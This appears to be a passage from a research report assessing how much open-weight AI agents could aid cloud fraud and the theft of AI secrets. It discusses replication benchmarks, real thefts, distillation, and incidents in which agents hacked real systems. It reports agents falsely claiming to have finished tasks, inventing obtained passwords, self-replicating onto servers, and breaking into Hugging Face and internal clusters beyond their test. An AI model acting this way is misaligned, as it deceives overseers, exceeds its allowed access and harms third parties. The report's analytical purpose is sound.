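In 2025 AISI published a much larger test, *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The families cover four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy of the model on new machines, and keeping it running there.

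Obtaining resources is the closest of these to cloud account abuse. According to AISI's own summary of *RepliBench*, the agent has to sign up for an AWS account in one task and faces a simple customer check in another, which requires a selfie and a matching identity document. Other tasks involve choosing and starting a rented machine of the right size, handling cryptocurrency, and persuading people to hand over money.

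AISI simulated outside services wherever it could. The agent that signed up for AWS used an imitation of the sign-up process, including the email and text message that confirm a new customer's details. The people the agent asked for money were also simulated.

In the tasks on obtaining weights, the agent must copy a model's weights to another server, past security measures of varying strength. A runaway closed model would need this ability to escape from its developer, but an agent running on an open model does not. For misuse, these tasks matter as a rough test of whether an agent could steal someone else's model.

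Black and colleagues scored the models by pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It also scored above 50% on the hardest version of nine families.

If attempts are independent, an agent can reach a pass@10 of 50% by succeeding only about 7% of the time, or roughly once in 15 attempts. The measure is useful for noticing an ability early, but much less useful for judging whether a single application to a wary provider would succeed.

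The models were best at tasks with a clear, predictable interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites and start suitable machines, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check. They could copy weights under simple security but had trouble with more realistic defences.

AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators came out after it ran the tests. Some other failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. An uncensored model would presumably refuse less often, so these scores may slightly understate what a misuser could achieve.

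### Newer models, fewer published scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench families and uses a plain success rate, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier pass@10 results. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The leading models still did best at obtaining compute and money and worst at the later stages. AISI gave no separate result for the identity check, so it is unclear whether models had improved at it as AISI expected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the progress was confined to controlled, simplified environments, and that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a model could do the same in the real world.

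No RepliBench scores for models released in 2026 appear to be public, and developers have less reason to publish such results than before. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has stopped making releases depend on it. These decisions were about runaway AI, but they also leave outsiders with less information about misuse.

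The best available estimate for open models is therefore an extrapolation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put them four to eight months behind closed models in general ability. If the same delay applies to these tasks, an open model reached the 60% level between late 2025 and spring 2026, and the open models of late 2026 should do better. But AISI suspected that open models might lag further on long agent tasks than on ordinary tests, and obtaining compute is such a task.

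### Copying a model onto another machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested open models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked 32 AI systems to install a working copy of themselves on another machine and gave each system ten attempts. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded seven times each. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

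Pan and colleagues presented this as a correction to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had judged the risk of self-replication minimal. The results are weaker evidence about whether agents can obtain compute, because the researchers supplied the login details for the new machine, which was a separate software environment on their own server. The agents showed that they could install complicated software on a computer somebody had given them.

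Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder by giving the agent no login. The agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The main results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
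| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for judging misuse, since an uncensored model wouldn't refuse, but it raises success rates a good deal. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 19% to 7%.

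The rise from 6% to 81% is too large to be chance. With only 36 runs per model, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, but those ranges are far apart. The improvement came in the steps after taking control of the server. Opus 4 took full control in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, but Opus 4 usually failed afterwards, when it had to transfer the files and get the copied model running.

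So the headline figure mostly reflects progress at installing software. Palisade had the Claude models copy Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because their own weights are on Anthropic's servers. Installing software is useful to a runaway AI with nobody to help it, but a thief who knows some system administration could do that part without a model.

Palisade had made the servers easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness and none of the protective layers that a company would normally add. The agent also knew which server to attack, and that server had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this step.

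Each success also yields only a modest amount of computing power. Air and colleagues estimate that the two chips Qwen3.5-122B needs cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or at most $192 a day. A thief would need more than 500 such servers, running around the clock, to match the $100,000 a day that the worst cases of LLMjacking have cost their victims. Copying can repeat itself, however. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in under three hours after a single instruction. The researchers had rented these servers and made them vulnerable, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real ones an agent could reach.

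### How the chances multiply

RepliBench tests each task separately, but a theft requires an agent to complete several in sequence. The chance of completing them all is the chance of completing the first, multiplied by the chance of completing each later task once the agent has completed the earlier ones.

In Palisade's tests, for example, the Qwen3.6-27B agent took control of the server in 28 of 48 runs (58%). It copied the model's files in 27 of those 28 (96%), and the copy worked in 16 of those 27 (59%). The agent therefore completed all three stages in a third of its runs (0.58 × 0.96 × 0.59 = 0.33), even though it succeeded at least 58% of the time at each stage.

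Agents are less likely to complete tasks with more stages. An agent that passes each stage 80% of the time will get through five stages in 33% of attempts and through ten in 11%. If there is one stage it can never pass, as with the identity check in RepliBench, it will never complete the task.

This arithmetic is reassuring only if the agent gets one attempt and works alone. If Qwen3.6-27B could try each stage up to three times, and every attempt were independent, its chances would rise to about 93% for taking control, nearly 100% for copying the files and 93% for getting the copy to work, or 86% overall. Restarting the whole chain after each failure would help less, because the agent would lose the progress it had made. Three attempts at the whole chain would give it a 70% chance of at least one success.

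Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood a problem will often misunderstand it again. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would be almost certain to pass at least once in eight, but the actual figure was 87%, evidently because it kept failing on some tasks.

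Two open models in the same test, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both scored 29% on a single attempt, but GLM-5.2 was more consistent. It passed all eight attempts on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on 0%. Kimi K3's inconsistency would make it a poor auditor, because an auditor has to be right every time, but it would matter less to a thief who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Whether a thief can keep trying depends on the target. If an installation fails, the agent loses only time and can start again. A failed application to a cloud provider may use up a false identity or a payment card, and it gives the provider something to compare with the next application. Multiplying single-attempt success rates is a better guide for these applications than pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

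Human help could raise these success rates. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the server in 30 of 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. If a person had stepped in after the takeover and finished the job competently, close to 64% of runs could have succeeded instead of 19%. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but it took control in 9 of 25 runs. Its score of zero can reassure an evaluator worried about runaway AI, but the nine takeovers matter more for misuse because a person could complete the remaining steps.

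The same goes for identity checks. Suppose a fraud has five stages, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each of four but no chance of passing the identity check. The agent always fails alone, but if a person handles the check, it has a 66% chance of completing the rest. Black and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind when they wrote that the ability to replicate could emerge soon through progress on the remaining weaknesses "or with human assistance".

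However, a person can't always complete the stage at which the agent fails. An identity check that stops the agent is also the hard part of the crime for a buyer on a sanctions list, who can't pass it honestly and would have to find a front company or somebody else's papers.

### Would the scores hold against a real provider?

AISI's imitation of AWS had no fraud team. A real provider can ask for more evidence, limit a new customer's spending, or approve an account and close it a week later. The task also ends roughly at sign-up, before the stage where Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks, the two men convicted of cloud fraud, ran into trouble. Both opened accounts successfully and then had to explain large unpaid bills. A test closer to their crimes would run for months and include a suspicious person checking the agent's account.

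Weaknesses like these are common in the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results could confidently be extended to real-world use. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it considered, RepliBench and the one from Fudan, had conflicting results.

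The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ in difficulty. Pan and colleagues asked for one working copy on a machine they provided, whereas some RepliBench tasks require a copy that can make further copies across a network. An agent could easily pass one test and fail the other. Neither study had an agent obtain computing power from a real company, so we wouldn't learn much about cloud fraud by settling the disagreement.

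The review covers models released up to mid-2025, before the improvement that Palisade measured. Uuk and colleagues also suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic test of cloud fraud would mean deceiving a company that hadn't agreed to it. A cloud provider could avoid this problem by testing agents against its own fraud team, with the team's managers knowing about the test.

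A hacking test in July 2026 accidentally produced some evidence about real services. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent with open internet access, running on a closed model, created fake identities on the software platform GitHub to get malicious code approved. The attempt ended when a human reviewer rejected the code. GitHub accounts are free, so this doesn't show that an agent could persuade a cloud company to extend it credit.

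## How have AI companies lost secrets, and could an agent take them?

Whether an agent could take an AI company's secrets depends first on their form. The weights of a leading model are very large files that stay on the company's servers, and few employees need to copy them. Training methods, code and chip designs fit in ordinary documents, which hundreds of engineers may need for their daily work. A finished model's behaviour is hardly secret, because the company sells access to the model.

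Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of compressed parameters would take 31 hours to copy, while a thousand pages of plain text, roughly 3 megabytes, would take a quarter of a second. A company can monitor or limit transfers as large as a model's parameters, but it can't stop documents from moving around, because its staff need to share them to do their work.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known cases of confirmed theft of model weights. But some weights have leaked after their makers shared them. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's network.

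### Employees who took documents

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

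Ding copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

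The Justice Department says he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's count as more than 1,000 files, or about 14,000 pages, with 105 documents central to the case. The larger figure probably covers everything he transferred. Those 14,000 pages average about 40 a day over the year, which would be hard to tell from an engineer's normal work by volume alone.

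Google discovered Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them. According to the original indictment of March 2024, it noticed some later uploads in early December 2023, but Ding explained them away and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. At the end of that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Ding faced up to 10 years in prison for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

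An AI agent might have been most useful to Ding after the theft. Turning 14,000 pages about Google's systems into a working supercomputer takes engineers who understand the designs. A model could explain those designs and help adapt the software, though Ding would still have needed the chips and the investors' money.

Companies also accuse departing staff of taking secrets to a rival, and these cases are often less clear. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it didn't describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

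Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, made a similar complaint in September 2025 about its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee who had joined Mercor. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor said it had no interest in them.

An engineer who lawfully changes jobs brings years of experience to the new employer, including a good idea of which training methods failed. No monitoring system can detect knowledge leaving this way, and a rival can get it by offering a higher salary. For a company with money, hiring such an engineer is the obvious alternative to having an agent steal the secret, at least when the secret is a method rather than a file.

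### False employees

Someone without access can try to get hired under a false identity. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad this way, mainly to earn foreign currency. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over schemes that had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. In one scheme, the department alleged, a person overseas accessed export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

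The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers were copying their employers' code. Some workers, when discovered, demanded money not to release it. The government hasn't named most of the employers, so it is unclear whether any leading AI developer was among them.

Microsoft and Anthropic both reported in 2025 that the workers relied on AI. Microsoft found them using it to alter photographs and improve their job applications. Anthropic found people holding technical jobs who seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude's help. If Anthropic was right, Claude was supplying skills that their jobs required and they lacked.

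An open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could also fill this role, and a fraudulent employee who ran it on private hardware would leave no conversations for an AI company to find. An open model plausibly helps more with this kind of fraud than with any other way an insider could take secrets, because most of the work is writing and programming.

The schemes still need people. In July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, where they earned about $17 million. Workers like these need someone they can trust in the United States, and they have to pass interviews with future colleagues. A model can do the assigned work well enough to keep the job, but a new employee at an AI company starts with limited access, gets more only if colleagues trust them, and may never reach the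 weights.

### Suppliers

AI companies share some of their secrets with other firms. Mercor, for example, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade material that developers use to train their models. This material reveals what a developer is trying to teach its next model and how it measures success. That information would be useful to a competitor even without the model's weights.

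In March 2026 Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by a compromise of widely used open-source software. Wired reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated. A criminal group claimed to have a very large quantity of confidential material from Mercor's customers, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Mercor's statement doesn't establish how much the intruders obtained.

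A supplier can also lose control of access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised people had used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had restricted this model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The reported access is much less serious than getting the model's weights, since Anthropic could shut these people out again.

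An agent's hacking skills are more useful for breaking into a supplier than for recruiting an insider, which depends more on a personal relationship. The supplier may also have weaker security than the AI company it serves, and some suppliers are probably the kind of small, poorly defended company that Kimi K3 could attack once someone had obtained access. An intruder could mostly find documents, data and code there, because an AI company has little reason to send its weights to a firm that grades training examples. Some cloud companies do hold the weights, but they usually have large security teams.

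### Customers who copy a model's behaviour

A customer can copy some of what a model does without breaking into anyone's network. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, focusing on reasoning, coding and tool use. The accounts were fraudulent partly because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

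Anthropic described a much bigger operation in September. *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), a report by the French technology site Begeek, says Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, most of them by the e-commerce and AI company Alibaba.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
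| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 |

The September total is about 12 times February's. Anthropic built better detection between the two months, so some of the increase may come from finding more of what was already happening.

Accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The large numbers of similar requests across accounts, all aimed at the same narrow abilities, were more revealing. Anthropic used technical data to connect them to particular companies, and in DeepSeek's case it says it traced accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within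 24 hours.

Anthropic published its totals and conclusions but not the underlying records. It is hardly neutral, since it competes with the companies it accuses and argues for export controls on chips in the same announcement. But other companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

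On September 8, 2026, three American agencies supported the accusation in a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies" (NSA, 2026). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded.

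Besides alleging distillation, Anthropic has claimed that Chinese developers passed their own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own model's work (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). Anthropic said this had exposed sensitive military and government data. In that case, the secrets at risk belonged to the developers' customers, who presumably did not know that an American company was receiving their questions.

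### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called the alleged distillation a heist.

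Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The short gap is a good argument against K3 owing most of its ability to Fable 5. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because a developer can add new examples in the last weeks of training. It also doesn't address Anthropic's February allegation, which concerned 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models.

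Other critics disputed the word "theft". Several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). In July, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

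Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, for example when companies make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors using distillation to take abilities they didn't develop. Fortune (2026) placed the case on the unclear boundary between theft and standard industry practice. Anthropic's accusation is awkward because the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its use of pirated books.

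Whether it is wrong to train a model on another model's answers is unsettled, and AI companies that trained on other people's writing are in a weak position to object. But opening accounts under false pretences to get those answers is deceptive, however the customer uses them. American companies' use of Chinese models is not comparable in this respect, because a company can download an open-weight model under its licence without lying to anyone.

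It is equally hard to say how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. There is some indirect evidence from November, by which time AI companies had tightened their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and that an anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the source is right, Z.AI had presumably been benefiting from distillation.

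An open agent could help with the dull parts of such a campaign, like writing varied questions and sorting the answers, but it is less clear that anyone needs this help. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies bought access from resale services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The Chinese companies also employ many skilled engineers. A lone amateur would gain more from an agent, but could afford to train only a small model on the answers.

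### A spying campaign run largely by a model

Most of these losses involved people using legitimate or purchased access. Two incidents show what agents have done after getting into real networks, and in both the agents ran on closed models.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closing accounts and notifying victims as it went.

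Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since a person had to check the results.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for omitting the victims' names and the technical traces that other companies normally use to check whether the same intruders have attacked them. Some researchers also doubted the estimate of 80% to 90%, which depends on how one counts the work. A model that makes thousands of small attempts performs most of the actions, even if people make the important decisions by choosing the targets and recognising a success. Others pointed out that Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and benefits when Claude appears powerful.

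These criticisms cast more doubt on the percentage than on the basic finding. Anthropic had access to the conversations, so it was well placed to know what its model had done, and admitting that spies had misused Claude did not obviously help its reputation. But without more detail we can't tell what the group took, or whether a competent team with ordinary hacking software would have done as well against the same 30 targets.

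### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second incident, in July 2026, had no human attacker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They also accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public collection.

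The agents' actions inside OpenAI itself drew less notice but are more relevant to AI secrets. The agents gained full administrative control of a cluster of research computers and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. OpenAI's account describes no theft of model weights. The agents had started on OpenAI's own machines, so their position was more like an employee's than an outsider's, and the episode doesn't show that an agent could break into a leading AI company from the internet. It does suggest that an agent might gain extensive access if someone got it past a company's outer defenses.

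Both companies were slow to discover what had happened. OpenAI staff noticed some odd behaviour by agents in late May, and an outage in early July led to a security response, but the people handling it didn't understand what the agents were doing. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on July 19, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in. It told Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21.

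OpenAI's first statements were brief. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued, according to Fortune (2026). A week after OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a full technical report in late August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, released an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

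The incident is better evidence than AISI's Zero Energy range in one respect, because both companies had staff who could have stopped the agents. The agents still had about eight days between entering Hugging Face and setting off the alert that led OpenAI to them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### What closed models imply for open ones

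Neither incident involved an open model, so neither proves that one could do the same. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". AISI's tests give this some support. AISI found that open models match closed ones after four to seven months. Counting from July 2026, an open model would match the Hugging Face agents between November 2026 and February 2027. But the delay could be longer, because AISI counts from a closed model's release, and OpenAI never released the model that led the break-in.

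A thief would also have to pay for the computing. OpenAI says the agents mostly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning, meaning text that a model generates while working through a problem. They also shared what they found, which pooled the computing power of separate test runs. OpenAI could easily absorb the cost, but someone running an open model on rented servers would have to pay for every failed attempt. A state could easily afford this for a valuable target, while an amateur might spend more than the stolen material was worth.

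OpenAI's agents also wasted much of this effort. Many already had a passing answer but kept breaking into systems because they misunderstood how the test was marked. They overloaded servers, interfered with one another and argued about whether to continue, and some refused to take part. A person directing them could have prevented much of this, so a similar model working for a thief might achieve more than they did.

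The biggest difference with an open model is that only the victim would be left to detect the theft. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the spies' requests passed through its servers, and it could close their accounts. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the software and instructions it puts around ChatGPT can make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. A thief running an open model would use no such monitoring or safeguards.

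Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to counter the July attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

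## How much would an open model add?

How much an open model would help a thief depends on what the thief lacks. A small criminal group, a company under export restrictions and a state intelligence service lack different things, and an open model can supply only some of them.

Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the danger that releasing a model adds. The term is easily misread as "low risk", so the newsletter AI Snake Oil had to explain that it means risk compared with closed models and with older technology such as the internet. Zhang adds that the comparison needs an agreed starting point, which is often hard to establish.

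### A small criminal group

Small groups tend to lack skill and labour, and one recent case suggests how far a model can make up for a lack of skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which obtained his working files, found that he often gave the models only vague instructions. The models did much of the technical work that he seemed unable to do himself.

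Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model he could run on his own machine. Palisade Research's copying test gives this some support, because Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.5 against the test's deliberately weak servers. The model's 27 billion parameters would take up about 13.5 gigabytes if heavily compressed, so they would fit on a good laptop. Compression may make the model less capable, but hardware, which keeps an amateur from running Kimi K3, is hardly a barrier for a model this small.

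Harder work is also affordable. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in tests for about $1,000 of computing. A small group could afford several failed attempts at that price.

There is much less evidence that an open model would help with cloud fraud. Ho Jun Jia, who posed as a video-game executive, depended on another man's credit, and an agent has no credit of its own. An agent also can't make mining cryptocurrency on stolen machines more profitable.

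### A company under export restrictions

A large AI company in China has capable engineers and plenty of money. It lacks a licence and needs people abroad who will buy chips in their own names and keep quiet about it, and a model can't provide either. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in the Supermicro case used false records to get orders approved inside the manufacturer. A model could write such records, but the company can also pay somebody to write them.

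Some of the companies in this position make the leading open models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI can each use their own model, with whatever safeguards they like, before anyone else downloads it, so publishing the weights adds almost nothing to what they can do. A restricted company with no model of its own would gain more, as would a small broker who needs help with correspondence.

Court papers show fairly well what these schemes needed, although many of the claims in them are untested. They are poor evidence of how much AI would help, because no prosecutor appears to have alleged that a model did the paperwork. A model could help more with renting chips abroad under a false identity, but the rule that gives people a reason to disguise such rentals took effect only in November 2026, and nobody has yet published a case of this kind.

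### A state service

An intelligence service can hire skilled people, pay for hardware and wait for years. An open model could still let the service's staff attack more targets at once, and it would remove the risk of a foreign company reading their work, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude in 2025.

Those spies chose a closed model run by an American company even though Chinese open models were freely available. The Ethiopian hacker, with far fewer resources, also chose closed models. Both presumably cared more about a model's ability than about privacy. But two cases are weak evidence, and the sample is biased because a spy who used an open model would be less likely to appear in a company's report. The choice between closed and open models should also become less obvious as open models improve.

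An open model would help some states more than others. A state with a strong AI industry may be able to get a model privately from a domestic developer, so a public release would add little. A state with no such industry could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on two servers, at a cost that would be negligible for almost any government. It would still have to get an agent into a well-defended company or find an employee willing to help, and there is no good evidence that an open model makes either much easier.

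### What the money could buy

The sums in this field range from tens of dollars to tens of billions. A long test run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 continuously takes about 16 data-centre chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that such chips rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. At $3.00, 16 of them would cost about $420,000 a year.

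The US$5.4 million of cloud services that Ho obtained would pay for nearly 13 such systems for a year at that price. This is a lot of computing for a criminal group that wants to run agents, but very little for anyone who wants to train a leading model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs that produce released models. The services Ho obtained would have covered about 1% of the cost of those final runs.

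Ho's $5.4 million would cover a larger share of final training runs at a smaller company. MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over roughly a year each, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.AI spent $216 million. Denain and Wu attribute 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.AI's to final training runs, or about $32 million and $27 million. The $5.4 million would have paid for a fifth of Z.AI's final runs, which might be enough for one small model.

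The servers allegedly diverted in the Supermicro case were worth $510 million, about what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024, and the buyers could use them for years. At $3.00 an hour, ten and a half months of computing on one of the chips that Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy would be worth the chip's $23,000 price, leaving aside electricity and the rest of the server. If a single company received all the diverted servers, it could probably have trained a model to the standard of 2024.

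The alleged shipments, worth $510 million, could not have kept up with the leading AI companies of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year, so $510 million would have covered about five days. That spending also includes serving customers, so it overstates the cost of training. But a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, about 75 times the value of the alleged shipments.

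| Amount | Where the figure comes from | Enough for | Far too little for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46 | One long test run with GLM-5.2 | One attempt on a small simulated network | Running a large model all year |
| $420,000 | A year's rent on 16 chips | One copy of Kimi K3, running constantly | Training a leading model |
| $5.4 million | Cloud services Ho obtained by fraud | Nearly 13 such copies for a year, or perhaps training one small model | A leading company's final training runs |
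| $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in about three weeks | Final training runs on OpenAI's 2024 scale | The research that came before those runs |
| $5 billion | OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | A year of work at the frontier in 2024 | One quarter of Anthropic's spending in 2026 |

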